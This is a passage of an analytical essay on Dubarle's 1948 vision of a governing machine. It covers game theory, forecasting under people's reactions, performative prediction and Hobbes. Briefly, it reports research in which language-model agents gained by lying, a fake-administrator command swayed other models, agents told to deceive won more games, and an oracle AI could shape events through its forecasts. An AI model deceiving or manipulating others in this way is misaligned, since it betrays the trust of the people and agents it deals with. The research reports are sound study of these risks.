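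A State that makes itself the only lender and then threatens to stop lending has created the danger from which it offers to protect the trader. This differs from a bank's everyday refusal of a loan, which nobody calls violence, because a customer turned down by one bank can try another.

This was not a remote possibility in France in 1948. The State had nationalised the Banque de France and the four largest deposit banks at the end of 1945, and had set up a planning office in January 1946. It was far from having complete control of credit, but Dubarle's readers knew what state planning could involve.

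Dubarle himself probably did not find the phrase reassuring. His next sentence says that admirers of *Brave New World* have plenty to dream about.

### Programs in games with many players

Since 1948 researchers have written programs for games that fall between chess and politics. Poker, for example, has hidden cards and often more than two players. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, which shows that a machine can play very well in a game that has no theoretical guarantee like von Neumann's. But the rules of poker forbid players to work together, so the problem of the majority game hardly comes up.

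Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy (2025)* points out that the game is zero-sum, yet players need coalitions to make progress.

In 2022 Meta's program Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy by combining a language model with planning algorithms. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mostly to better strategy, and less to its skill at communicating. According to Bakhtin (2022), the researchers also did not tell the human players in these games that one of them was a machine, partly because people deal differently with artificial partners. This put the players at a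 disadvantage that citizens would not necessarily share, since a government would find it hard to keep its machine secret from a whole country.

Some Diplomacy research leaves out negotiation, as in *DipLLM (2025)*, where one agent plays against six copies of another. Duffy and colleagues compared the game with and without negotiation, using general-purpose language models that had no special training for it. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Scores depended mainly on how long a player survived and how many supply centres (the cities that support its armies) it held. OpenAI's o3 led the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to attack them.

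They also tested persuasion. A model playing Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, had one round of messages to improve its relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed the other players' attitudes more than twice as much. All the targets were copies of one small model, so the results are weak evidence about people.

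*MINDGAMES (2026)* reports on a much larger contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, with 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The contest included a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which the agents could talk before each secret choice to cooperate or defect, and a six-player version of Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate the majority. Many agents could not follow the rules reliably. Errors were so common in Mafia that an agent could rise in the rankings by surviving its opponents' mistakes, which makes the results there a poor measure of political skill. The rankings in the prisoner's dilemma were more trustworthy.

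The closest test of Dubarle's claim is a conquest game from April 2026. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put four players on a map of twelve territories. Each player had a secret goal of controlling two particular regions and could see only the territories it held or bordered. Players could negotiate in private, but nothing enforced their deals. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI agents. AI agents then played from the same starting positions without humans. In a further experiment with 162 positions, the researchers changed how the agents negotiated.

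| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| **82 starting positions** | |
| Humans | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |
| Mixed group of six AI models | 22.0% |
| **162 starting positions, mixed group** | |
| No special instructions | 22.2% |
| Unable to negotiate | 12.3% |
| Limited to one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

If all four players were equally good, each would win a quarter of the games. The best model, Gemini, won far more than that and did about as well as people, so a machine can clearly play shrewdly in a game of shifting alliances. But it still lost more than half its games, which is far from cornering every opponent in all circumstances. These were the models of early 2026, and later ones may well do better.

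The experiment on negotiation is relevant to Dubarle's other privilege. An agent that could not negotiate won little more than half as often as before. Similarly, B and C lose everything in the majority game when they cannot deal with each other. A State that controlled who could negotiate with whom would have an advantage even over equally shrewd players.

### Fixed rules and a known score

The designers of all these games decided what counts as a legal move. Duffy and colleagues gave their models a list of every legal order, and the game still rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the orders the models submitted. No such list exists for a government or its opponents. Traders who lose their credit might start a mutual bank, bribe an official or found a political party. To calculate the value of each coalition, the machine would have to account for these possibilities in advance. Players can also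 change the rules during the game, which Dubarle regards as a more serious obstacle than the volume of data.

Programs can also practise. O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games, and a player who lost one could start the next on equal terms. A government cannot replay a financial crisis, and a trader ruined by one may not get another chance.

Finally, a game needs a score, and governments have no agreed test of success. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave each player a single number to maximise and assumed players could compensate one another in something like money. In *Cooperate to Compete* a player wins by holding two regions, and nobody disputes the result. When a government considers closing a coal mine, the miners and the Treasury will disagree about how much each job should count against the cost, so the machine cannot find the most favourable decision until somebody chooses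 the weights.

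## Would people's reactions defeat the machine?

Dubarle thought people's reactions might defeat the machine. He writes that the governing machine is, "perhaps fortunately", not something for the very near future, and he names two obstacles. The first is the volume of information that a State would have to collect and process quickly, which he calls a very serious problem. The second is the stability of prediction, meaning whether forecasts stay accurate, or eventually become accurate, once people react to them. He thinks we cannot yet seriously hope to master that problem.

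His main reason is that the rules of the human game change over time, partly because the game itself creates new material situations and partly because the players react to the results they see at each moment. A petrol tax, for example, can cause both kinds of change. After a few years drivers own smaller cars, so the same tax brings in less money. They have also learned to expect increases, so a rumour of one, which once had no effect, now makes them all rush to fill up. Dubarle adds that such changes can be extremely rapid.

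Dubarle concludes that all this makes the mechanical manipulation of human situations "perhaps radically fruitless". He leaves open that science might overcome both obstacles, since he writes "perhaps" and attaches the word *encore* (still) to each obstacle.

Faster machines and bigger files help with the first obstacle, but they may do nothing for the second. A State could know everything about its citizens and still not know how they will respond to what it does with that knowledge.

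### The volume of information

France had about 40 million people in 1948. If the machine kept only 100 digits on each of them, enough for an age, an address, an occupation and an income, it would need to store 4 billion digits. ENIAC's electronic memory held 200 digits. A cheap phone can now store the whole file, and storage was becoming less of an obstacle long before such phones existed. In the 1980 newspaper column that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's article, Lucien Kalfon reported that the average French person was already on file 200 times.

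Collecting the information is harder than storing it. In 1949 the American pollster Elmo Roper tried assigning interviewers in New York specific homes to visit, instead of letting them choose. In *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (2006), the historian Sarah Igo quotes the interviewers' reports. One interviewer met locked front doors, buildings without doorbells and doormen who threw her out. In Harlem she frightened a woman who believed the FBI was after her. Another interviewer suspected that the people she reached were not giving her their most honest answers. Roper decided the method was impractical.

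A government can use the records that people leave when they pay, travel or telephone instead of interviewing them at home. These records are valuable because they show what people did under past conditions, but they contain no direct evidence of how people would respond to a measure that nobody has tried.

### The polls of 1948

Dubarle gives one example of unstable prediction. He writes that what happened to "the Gallup system" at President Truman's election, eight weeks before the article, seems to be a fairly good one. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*, a teaching page on statistics, lists the final forecasts of the three main polling organisations beside the result, in percentages of the vote.

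| Candidate | Crossley | Gallup | Roper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Truman | 45 | 44 | 38 | 50 |
| Thomas Dewey | 50 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Others | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

According to Time, George Gallup predicted 49.5 percent of the vote for Dewey and 44.5 percent for Truman, a five-point win for Dewey. Truman won by about five points, so Gallup misjudged the margin by about ten.

Gallup offered two explanations the day after. Truman had won back votes from Henry Wallace, who was running to his left, and many undecided voters had also chosen Truman. The first can explain little, since the minor candidates' combined share in the table fell by only about one point. The second could explain more. Suppose that 8 percent of voters were undecided, that Gallup left them out of his percentages, and that they all then voted for Truman. Dewey's share would fall from 49.5 to 45.5 percent and Truman's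 would rise from 44.5 to 48.9, which is close to the result. But it is hard to believe that all the undecided voters chose Truman.

The Social Science Research Council, which represented American social scientists, appointed a committee of inquiry eight days after the election. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and colleagues (1949) published its findings in *The pre-election polls of 1948*. The committee found that the pollsters had made errors both in choosing and interviewing their samples and in turning the answers into a forecast, where they misjudged undecided voters and missed changes of mind late in the campaign. It identified eight steps in all at which errors could enter, Igo notes, and saw no reason to think that errors of this size would be unlikely in future.

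The sampling errors do not fit Dubarle's explanation, because a skewed sample gives the wrong answer even if no voters change their minds. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* records that all three organisations used quota sampling, in which interviewers must find a set number of people of each type but choose the individuals themselves. The interviewers were mostly middle-class and tended to avoid the poorest households, so the samples leaned towards the Republicans. Critics had pointed this out in the early 1940s.

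A University of Michigan survey supports this reading. In October 1948, researchers there were surveying a national sample about foreign policy and added two questions at the last minute. One asked whether people were almost certain to vote, and the other whether they planned to vote Republican, Democratic or something else. The answers showed a race too close to call, according to the university's Institute for Social Research. The Michigan centre was a leading academic user of probability sampling, which selects respondents by chance. A single survey with two questions on the election could have come closer to the result by luck, but it suggests that much of Truman's support could be detected a month before the vote.

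Voters' late changes of mind fit Dubarle's argument better. W. Joseph Campbell, who has written a history of American polling failures, explains in Brink News that Gallup and Crossley had largely finished their interviews by mid-October and missed a decisive shift to Truman. Roper had announced two months before the election that he would publish nothing more unless a political miracle occurred. The pollsters could have avoided this mistake by continuing to poll, although no poll can cover what people decide on the way to the polling station. At a pollsters' conference in June 1949, the statistician Stuart Rice supposed that strong partisans are fairly rare and that most voters are close to indifferent (*Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research*, 1949). A slight change of feeling could then make a great many of them switch sides, and Rice asked how stable their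 opinions were.

Turnout comes closest to what Dubarle had in mind. The pollsters assumed that workers, black Americans and poor women would vote less than other people, as they had before, and adjusted their figures accordingly. In 1948 these groups turned out in larger numbers than expected. Roper said that the labour vote had upset "the statistical allowance we normally make". That allowance was a rule of the game, in Dubarle's sense, and the rule had changed. Roper had an interest in this explanation, because it made the failure look like the result of voters' unexpected behaviour rather than his own mistake.

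The errors in sampling, timing and turnout could have caused the failure even if no voters reacted to the polls, though some Republicans may have stayed at home because the polls showed Dewey safely ahead. Still, the idea of a public that refuses to be predicted was attractive. Richard Strout rejoiced in the *New Republic* that Americans "couldn't be ticketed by polls", as the History News Network (2020) recalls. A more prosaic explanation was in print before Dubarle's article. Dominic Lusinchi (2018), who has studied the inquiry, cites a *New York Times* report of 27 December 1948 headlined "Poll Errors Laid to Poor Judgment".

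Lusinchi also gives a reason not to treat the inquiry as conclusive. Social scientists were then seeking a place in the planned National Science Foundation, and the committee kept an awkward dispute about sampling methods from becoming the focus. If this affected its conclusions, the sampling was probably worse than the report suggests, which would make the election an even weaker example for Dubarle.

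The pollsters reacted to the 1948 result. Gallup no longer dared to ignore undecided voters, and his final figures in 1952 were 47 per cent for Dwight Eisenhower, 40 for Adlai Stevenson and 13 undecided. Like most of his colleagues, he explained at length why Eisenhower's lead might not be real. Eisenhower won easily. According to Time, Gallup would have come within one per cent if he had left out the undecided, as he used to.

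### Can a published forecast be right?

The pilot did not read the predictor's forecast, but people can read a published forecast of an election or a price, and their reactions can change the outcome. Economists had worried about this before Dubarle wrote. Oskar Morgenstern, later von Neumann's co-author, argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because they could defeat themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani described the regress behind this argument in *Reflexive Prediction*, while defending their own solution to it. If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reactions, people react to the adjusted forecast and make it wrong as well, and so on without end.

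In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about markets, showed that the regress need not be fatal. Suppose that a pollster publishes the forecast *p*, the share of the vote a candidate will receive, and that the share the candidate actually receives is *R*(*p*). The function *R* is the reaction rule. The forecast is correct if

*R*(*p*) = *p*

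so the question is whether some *p* satisfies the equation. It does if *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A share of the vote cannot be less than 0 or more than 1. If the pollster forecasts 0, the result is therefore at least as high as the forecast, and if the pollster forecasts 1, it is at most as high. Somewhere between the two the result must pass from being above the forecast to being below it, and at that point they are equal. For several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the 1954 authors used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that does the same job.

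Suppose that more of a candidate's supporters stay at home when the forecast lead is larger, so that a forecast vote share of *p* leads to an actual share of 0.60 − 0.2*p*. If a pollster forecasts 0.60, the candidate will get 0.48. If the pollster instead forecasts 0.50, the forecast will be correct because it already allows for the reaction, since 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50.

The assumption of continuity can fail. Suppose that a party wins 45 per cent of the vote whenever it is forecast to win half or more, because its supporters relax, and 55 per cent whenever it is forecast to win less, because they make a great effort. No forecast can then be correct, since any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high and any forecast below 50 per cent is too low.

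The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the correct forecast when there is one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction rule, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. He also cites a 1964 extension by Rothschild to farm prices, where growers decide how much to plant before they know what they will be paid. There, the price swings less and less and settles down if the public forecast is perfect, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that when the state of the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

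### Forecasts that settle and forecasts that do not

A forecaster who does not know the reaction rule could look for the correct forecast by trial and error, publishing each result as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react. The table compares the rule above with a stronger one, 1.25 − 1.5*p*, under which each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote share by a point and a half. The correct forecast is 0.5 in both cases.

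| Round | Mild reaction: forecast | Result | Strong reaction: forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.504 | 0.47 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.4992 | 0.545 | 0.4325 |
| 4 | 0.4992 | 0.50016 | 0.4325 | 0.60125 |

With the mild reaction, each forecast is a fifth as far from 0.5 as the one before, and after four rounds it is close enough to be right in practice. With the strong reaction, the forecaster starts closer to the truth, but the distance grows by half each round. By the ninth round the forecaster predicts that the candidate will get every vote, and from then on the forecast alternates between every vote and none.

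This is presumably what Dubarle means by stability "in the mathematical sense of the term". A correct forecast exists in both columns, so the 1954 result applies to both, but in the second column the forecast is unstable, and a small departure from it grows.

The second forecaster could do better by changing the forecast less each time. If each new forecast is halfway between the old forecast and the last result, the forecasts after 0.52 are 0.495, 0.50125 and 0.4997, and they settle quickly. Strong reactions alone therefore do not defeat the machine, provided it has time for several attempts and people react the same way each time.

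Palacio-Vera's model includes both "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route to avoid traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how strongly people believe it, because people revise their expectations after each mistake. If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, the forecaster can make it come true by announcing it. For example, a trusted official who predicts that a bank will fail on Friday will probably be right.

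When several forecasts would each come true if published, a governing machine determines what happens by choosing which one to publish, and this is closer to power than to knowledge. Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies the problem for an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions but is rewarded for accuracy and can influence events through its answers.

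A State could not avoid all this by keeping its forecasts secret, because the governing machine is supposed to act on what it foresees. If it expects a wheat shortage and starts buying wheat, the merchants will notice and raise their prices without having read any forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction were those of private forecasts, the ones nobody hears about, but people can still react to the policies based on such forecasts. The economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in 1976 that patterns in past economic data may break down when a government bases a new policy on them, because people adapt to the policy.

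### Performative prediction

In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave the subject a new name, performative prediction, and a more general theory. They had in mind models that banks, hospitals and websites repeatedly retrain on data that the previous version helped to produce. For example, a credit-scoring model affects who gets a loan and on what terms, and so affects who defaults. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that results from its own use. Retraining it then produces the same model, just as a pollster who forecasts 0.5 in the example has no reason to change the forecast.

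The condition for reaching such a model by simple retraining is

ρ = *Lβ*/*γ* < 1

Farina and Perdomo restate the definitions in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). *L* is the strength of people's reaction, measured by how much the data can change when the model changes a little. *β* measures how much a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model, and *γ* measures how sharply the model's errors grow as it moves away from the best setting. Retraining two versions of the model leaves them at most ρ times as far apart as they were before. For the pollster, who tries to minimise the squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal and cancel out, leaving ρ = 0.2 for the mild reaction and 1.5 for the strong one, as in the table.

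The condition is still standard. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives it in the equivalent form *L* < *γ*/*β*. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also uses it, for models that learn from limited and therefore noisy samples. There the forecaster retrains repeatedly, ignores the early rounds and averages the later ones. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), so it is about ten times as large for ρ = 0.99 as for ρ = 0.9.

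Real applications often violate the condition. Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on people's reactions "patently false in practice", because decisions tend to have thresholds. If a doctor treats every patient whose estimated risk is above a certain level, a tiny change in the estimate can make a large difference to a patient's health. Governments often use thresholds too, for benefits, taxes and inspections. Without the restrictions, a stable model may not exist, and where one does, finding it can be a type of problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

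Choosing among several models at random gets round this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a forecaster who keeps retraining, with a small smoothing adjustment, and then picks at random from the successive models reaches a kind of stability whatever rule people's reactions follow. This is a real advance on the work of 1954, but stable forecasts can still be inaccurate. For the party whose supporters relax at 50 per cent, a pollster can toss a coin and publish either 50 or slightly under 50. The party then gets 45 after the first forecast and 55 after the second, so the pollster is about five points out at every election. The forecasts still count as stable because no single fixed forecast would have fitted those results better.

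Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reached a similar conclusion about calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts of social events efficiently, however people react, which Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had not shown. He also proved that such forecasts can be useless. If a bank's depositors believe the official forecast so completely that the chance of failure is whatever the forecaster announces, a forecast of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but is the least informative forecast possible. A forecast of zero would be equally well calibrated and would save the bank.

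The research most relevant to a government concerns how many attempts a forecaster needs. Farina and Perdomo distinguish the amount of data from the number of times the forecaster can put a new model into use and observe the result. A large social media platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly *d* log(1/*ε*) launches, where *d* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and *ε* is the error the forecaster will tolerate. They also prove that, for the hardest reaction rules and small enough errors, no method can do much better. With ten quantities and an error of one in a thousand, the formula gives about seventy launches, ignoring constant factors. A government that changes its policy once a year, at the budget, would need about seventy years.

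Solving Dubarle's first obstacle therefore does not solve the second. Even a national census after a tax change gives only one observation of how the country reacts to a tax change.

### AI forecasts of what people will answer

Language models have made it much easier to estimate the "average psychology" that Dubarle lists among the machine's inputs. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. It predicted their choices in economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma less accurately.

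In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast the effect of a message or a change of wording, which is closer to what a government would want. They collected 70 survey experiments on national samples in the United States and asked GPT-4 to predict the results. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were as accurate for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. But the model tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

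Other tests have gone worse. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as the respondents to a national election survey and rate social groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little from person to person, and the relationships between answers were often wrong. Slightly rewording the request changed the results, as did repeating the same request three months later.

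Current models are far more capable than these, which date from 2024 or earlier, but a better model would not change the design of the tests. In all of them, people answered without having seen the forecast, and nobody used it to govern them. The tests therefore provide good evidence that people's answers follow a regular pattern, but almost none about whether the pattern would persist if a government acted on it.

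### Rules that drift

The discussion so far has assumed that people's reactions follow the same rule in every round. Dubarle's main point is that the rule changes, and this is the strongest part of his argument.

A slow, steady drift is a minor problem. If the 0.60 in the mild rule, 0.60 − 0.2*p*, rises by 0.03 each round, the correct forecast rises by 2.5 points a round. A forecaster who always publishes the last result will soon be 2.5 points too low every time. This error persists but is easy to spot, and a forecaster who notices the trend can correct it by adding 2.5 points.

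A change in the strength of the reaction is more dangerous. Suppose a forecaster has worked under the mild rule for years and has come within one point of the correct forecast. People then become more sensitive to forecasts, so the strong rule now applies. The one-point error grows by half each round and exceeds eleven points after six rounds. The forecaster could not have predicted this change from the long record of success, because that record dates from when the old rule applied.

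Dubarle's observation that the rules depend on time does not show on its own that prediction must fail, because the machine could learn how the rules change. If people's sensitivity to forecasts rises whenever unemployment does, the model can include unemployment and so predict the change. Similarly, a machine could still play chess if the rules changed every Sunday according to a published timetable. But the machine would have to learn each new rule before the next one replaced it, and with one observation per budget it would often be too late.

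Some forecasting methods work even without a stable rule. Perdomo's result builds on algorithms that keep their forecasts calibrated over a long run even if an opponent chooses each outcome to make them fail. Their average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller. But calibration is a modest aim. If an opponent makes an event happen every other time, a forecaster who always gives it a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated despite missing the pattern.

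The hardest changes to foresee are inventions, such as a mutual bank founded by traders who have lost their credit. Such a move is not in the data, so the machine would have to generate the idea before people did. An exceptionally capable machine might do so, but the people reacting to it could use machines too.

Dubarle's "perhaps" is therefore about right. People's reactions do not make forecasting impossible in principle, and mild, lasting reactions hardly disturb it, but reactions can change too fast for any forecaster who has to learn from experience. A State that wanted reliable forecasts would have a motive to slow these changes. Dubarle thought stability could be restored if the public were not aware enough to react or willingly deferred to a few leaders, and either condition would slow the changes.

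## What is the new Leviathan, and when could it arise?

As far as one can judge, Dubarle writes, only two conditions can make the human game stable. The first is that most players are unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, who can also organise "un dispositif de paralysie de la conscience des masses", an apparatus for paralysing the awareness of the masses. The second is that people are willing enough to rely on one or a few leaders, who enjoy arbitrary privileges for the sake of stability. He thinks this helps explain why the century was wavering between endless turbulence and "a prodigious political Leviathan". The new Leviathan is therefore a State that has made its people predictable enough to govern by calculation.

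### How unawareness steadies a forecast

People who don't know about a forecast cannot react to it. Not everyone has to be ignorant, as the strong reaction rule from the election example shows. Each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's vote by a point and a half, and the forecasts swung further and further from the correct figure of 50 per cent. Suppose now that a share *s* of the voters never hear the forecast and always vote as they would after a correct one. The result becomes

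*R*(*p*) = 0.5 − 1.5(1 − *s*)(*p* − 0.5)

and the forecasts settle if 1.5(1 − *s*) is less than 1, so *s* has to be more than a third. If 60 per cent of voters hear nothing, a forecaster who starts at 0.52 gets 0.488, then 0.5072, then 0.4957, and is soon close enough. The other 40 per cent still react as strongly as before. Dubarle asks only for "sufficient" unawareness, and in this example a minority of ignorant voters is sufficient.

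The rules also change more slowly when people are unaware. Drivers who never notice a pattern in petrol taxes don't learn to fill up before the next increase. But they still buy smaller cars when petrol is expensive, and neither of Dubarle's conditions prevents this kind of material change.

Dubarle may have found the idea of an exploitable public in *Cybernetics*. Wiener objects that von Neumann's players are all perfectly intelligent and ruthless, whereas real games have fools as well as knaves. A fool's behaviour is "as predictable as the struggles of a rat in a maze", and the knaves study it with opinion polls and radio ratings. Wiener found some comfort in the fact that nobody is entirely a fool or a knave, and he thought the average man was reasonably intelligent about things that come to his direct attention. This is less comforting for Dubarle's subject, because people seldom encounter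 something like a national credit plan directly.

Even if the public notices nothing, the informed players can still fight one another. Three parties with excellent pollsters could divide an ignorant electorate among themselves and still bargain endlessly, as in the majority game. Wiener expected such players to keep betraying each other. Stability would require a single informed player or a lasting coalition, and Dubarle doesn't explain how either would arise.

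### Why the leaders' privileges can be arbitrary

People who defer may know a forecast, but they don't try to gain from it. In the majority game, the bargaining over the prize ends at once if B and C accept whatever A decides. It would end just as quickly with B or C in charge, which is probably why Dubarle calls the privileges arbitrary. A leader who held the position on merit would have to keep proving that merit, and each challenge would reopen the bargaining.

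How much deference the leader needs depends on the division. If A gives everyone a third, B and C each give up a sixth, because they could have had half each by combining. If A keeps 0.9 and leaves them 0.05 each, they each give up 0.45. A fair leader therefore needs less deference than a greedy one, a difference that Dubarle ignores. B and C will also accept a poor share more readily if they don't know that they could get half.

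### Other ways to make a society stable

Dubarle calls this a "hard lesson of cold mathematics", but he gives no proof that only these two conditions suffice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves described another possibility. Their stable sets represent standards of behaviour that players know and accept, with no need for a leader. Traffic lights are an everyday example. Drivers can predict one another better because they know and follow the rule. They defer to the authority that put up the lights, but it has no special right to drive through on red.

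Publishing a forecast can also help make it accurate. A railway timetable is a public forecast, and it stays accurate partly because passengers and railway staff plan around it. In the election examples, too, forecasts could reach a stable value even though every voter knew them.

Wiener gives a third counterexample in his account of village life. He says that small, close-knit communities have a good deal of homeostasis, the ability of a system to keep itself steady, as a body does with its temperature. Villagers know what their neighbours do, and anyone who habitually takes advantage of others faces public disapproval, which may eventually become so oppressive that he leaves. Wiener thinks large societies work differently, because wealth and privacy protect powerful people from their neighbours' opinion. He considers control of the means of communication the most effective force preventing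 a society from steadying itself.

Dubarle's list is therefore too short if he means stability in general, but easier to defend if he means the stability of a game that the State always wins. Accepted rules would bind the State as well as everyone else, and open forecasts would give its opponents the same information. Unawareness and deference let the State keep its advantage. Dubarle does not argue this himself. He doesn't discuss constitutions or courts, and he mentions an election only as an example of a failed forecast.

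### When the protection fails

People's reactions can defeat the governing machine only while people are aware enough to react and unwilling to defer to it. A ruler whose forecasts keep failing can look for a better machine or try to make people easier to predict. The second approach can begin with good intentions. For example, a planning office might keep its price forecasts secret to discourage speculators, but this also leaves the public knowing less.

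Dubarle misses a disadvantage for the ruler, perhaps because he leaves feedback out of his account. A government learns that a policy is going wrong from people's reactions. If traders don't know why they have lost their credit, or no longer think of objecting, the government may take longer to notice a mistake in the plan.

Dubarle is ambivalent about unpredictability. He was writing three years after the Second World War, and the alternative he offers to the Leviathan is endless turbulence. He says it is only "perhaps" fortunate that the machine is remote.

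The new Leviathan might arise before the governing machine is built. Dubarle thinks the machine is some way off, yet he writes that "today" we risk the world he describes. Both of his conditions are political, and a government could largely meet them with newspapers, radio and a single party. Readers in 1948 would probably have thought of Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, although he names neither. Computers would then let such a State make full use of a public it had already made predictable.

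### Hobbes's artificial man

Hobbes also begins *Leviathan* with machines. He asks why an automaton that moves by springs and wheels should not count as having artificial life, since the heart is only a spring and the nerves are strings. He then describes the State as an artificial man, with magistrates for joints, counsellors for memory, and reward and punishment for nerves. Dubarle compares calculators with the nervous system but does not mention the resemblance to Hobbes. However, the joints and memory of Hobbes's artificial man are people, while the governing machine would take over much of the counsellors' work.

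In Hobbes's account, people create a State by agreeing with one another to hand their right to govern themselves to one ruler or assembly. Each of them then counts as having authorized everything the ruler does. Because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", the ruler must be frightening enough to make people keep the agreement. A State can also begin with conquest, when the defeated submit to save their lives. Hobbes says people act from fear in both cases, of one another when they make the agreement and of the conqueror when they submit.

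| | Hobbes's Leviathan | Dubarle's State |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets its power | By agreement or conquest | Through people's unawareness or deference |
| Why people obey | They fear punishment | They can only cooperate or face ruin |
| What it provides | Peace and common defence | Statistical happiness |

Dubarle's State is closer to Hobbes's than it appears in the table, although it needs neither a covenant nor open force. Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear were binding, so he might have compared a trader who cooperates to avoid bankruptcy with a soldier who surrenders to save his life. Deference is also close to Hobbes's covenant, in which people submit their judgement to the ruler's.

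The larger difference is unawareness, because people cannot agree to an arrangement they don't know about. Hobbes says that bees and ants live together without a ruler to frighten them partly because they "do not see, nor think they see, any fault" in how their community is run. People do see faults, and many think they could govern better. If Dubarle's State could paralyse their awareness, they would become more like Hobbes's bees, and the State would have less need to frighten them.

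The missing covenant also explains why Dubarle can call his State unjust. Hobbes says that a ruler may act wickedly but cannot do his subjects an injustice, because they have authorised his actions. Unaware subjects have authorised nothing, so this defence does not apply to Dubarle's State.

Dubarle calls Hobbes's Leviathan merely a pleasant joke, which rather underestimates it. Hobbes gives the ruler the right to decide which doctrines endanger peace, who may address crowds and who should examine books before publication. He writes that the good government of people's actions lies "in the well governing of opinions", so he would have understood the purpose of Dubarle's machine very well.

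### The world city and statistical happiness

Dubarle's last image is an enormous "cité mondiale". *Cité* here means more a political community than a very large town, like the Latin *civitas* that Hobbes gives as a name for the State. Dubarle considered a single world government the simpler case for the machine. Such a government would have no foreign rivals to forecast, but its subjects would have no other country to flee to or compare with their own.

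In this world, he says, "primitive" injustice, deliberate and conscious of itself, would be the only possible condition of a statistical happiness of the masses. *Primitive* here means original. In logic, Dubarle's field, a primitive term is one that a theory starts from without defining. The sense fits because the leaders' arbitrary privilege comes first and the rest of the system depends on it.

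Dubarle argues that mass happiness requires a plan, the plan requires reliable forecasts, and the forecasts require either an exploited public or arbitrary leaders. This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that planners sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, because it makes injustice a precondition of mass happiness and not just a side effect. The argument fails if accepted rules or open forecasts can provide enough stability, or if people can be reasonably happy without a central plan. Dubarle does not discuss either possibility.

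The happiness is "statistical" because the machine works with averages. Suppose a measure makes 99 people better off by 2 each and one person worse off by 100. The total rises by 98 and the average by almost 1, so the machine would count the measure as a success. A government could add a rule against ruining anyone, but raising the average doesn't require one.

Dubarle says that this world would be worse than hell for "any lucid soul". A lucid person would see the injustice and still have to choose between ruin and cooperation. If nearly everyone else was unaware, that person's reaction would hardly affect the forecast, so the State could leave them alone. The leaders would presumably be lucid too, since the injustice is deliberate, and Dubarle makes no exception for them. He does not explain the comparison, but as a Dominican, he would have believed that people go to hell for their own sins,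 whereas the lucid person here may have done nothing wrong.

### Huxley's Brave New World

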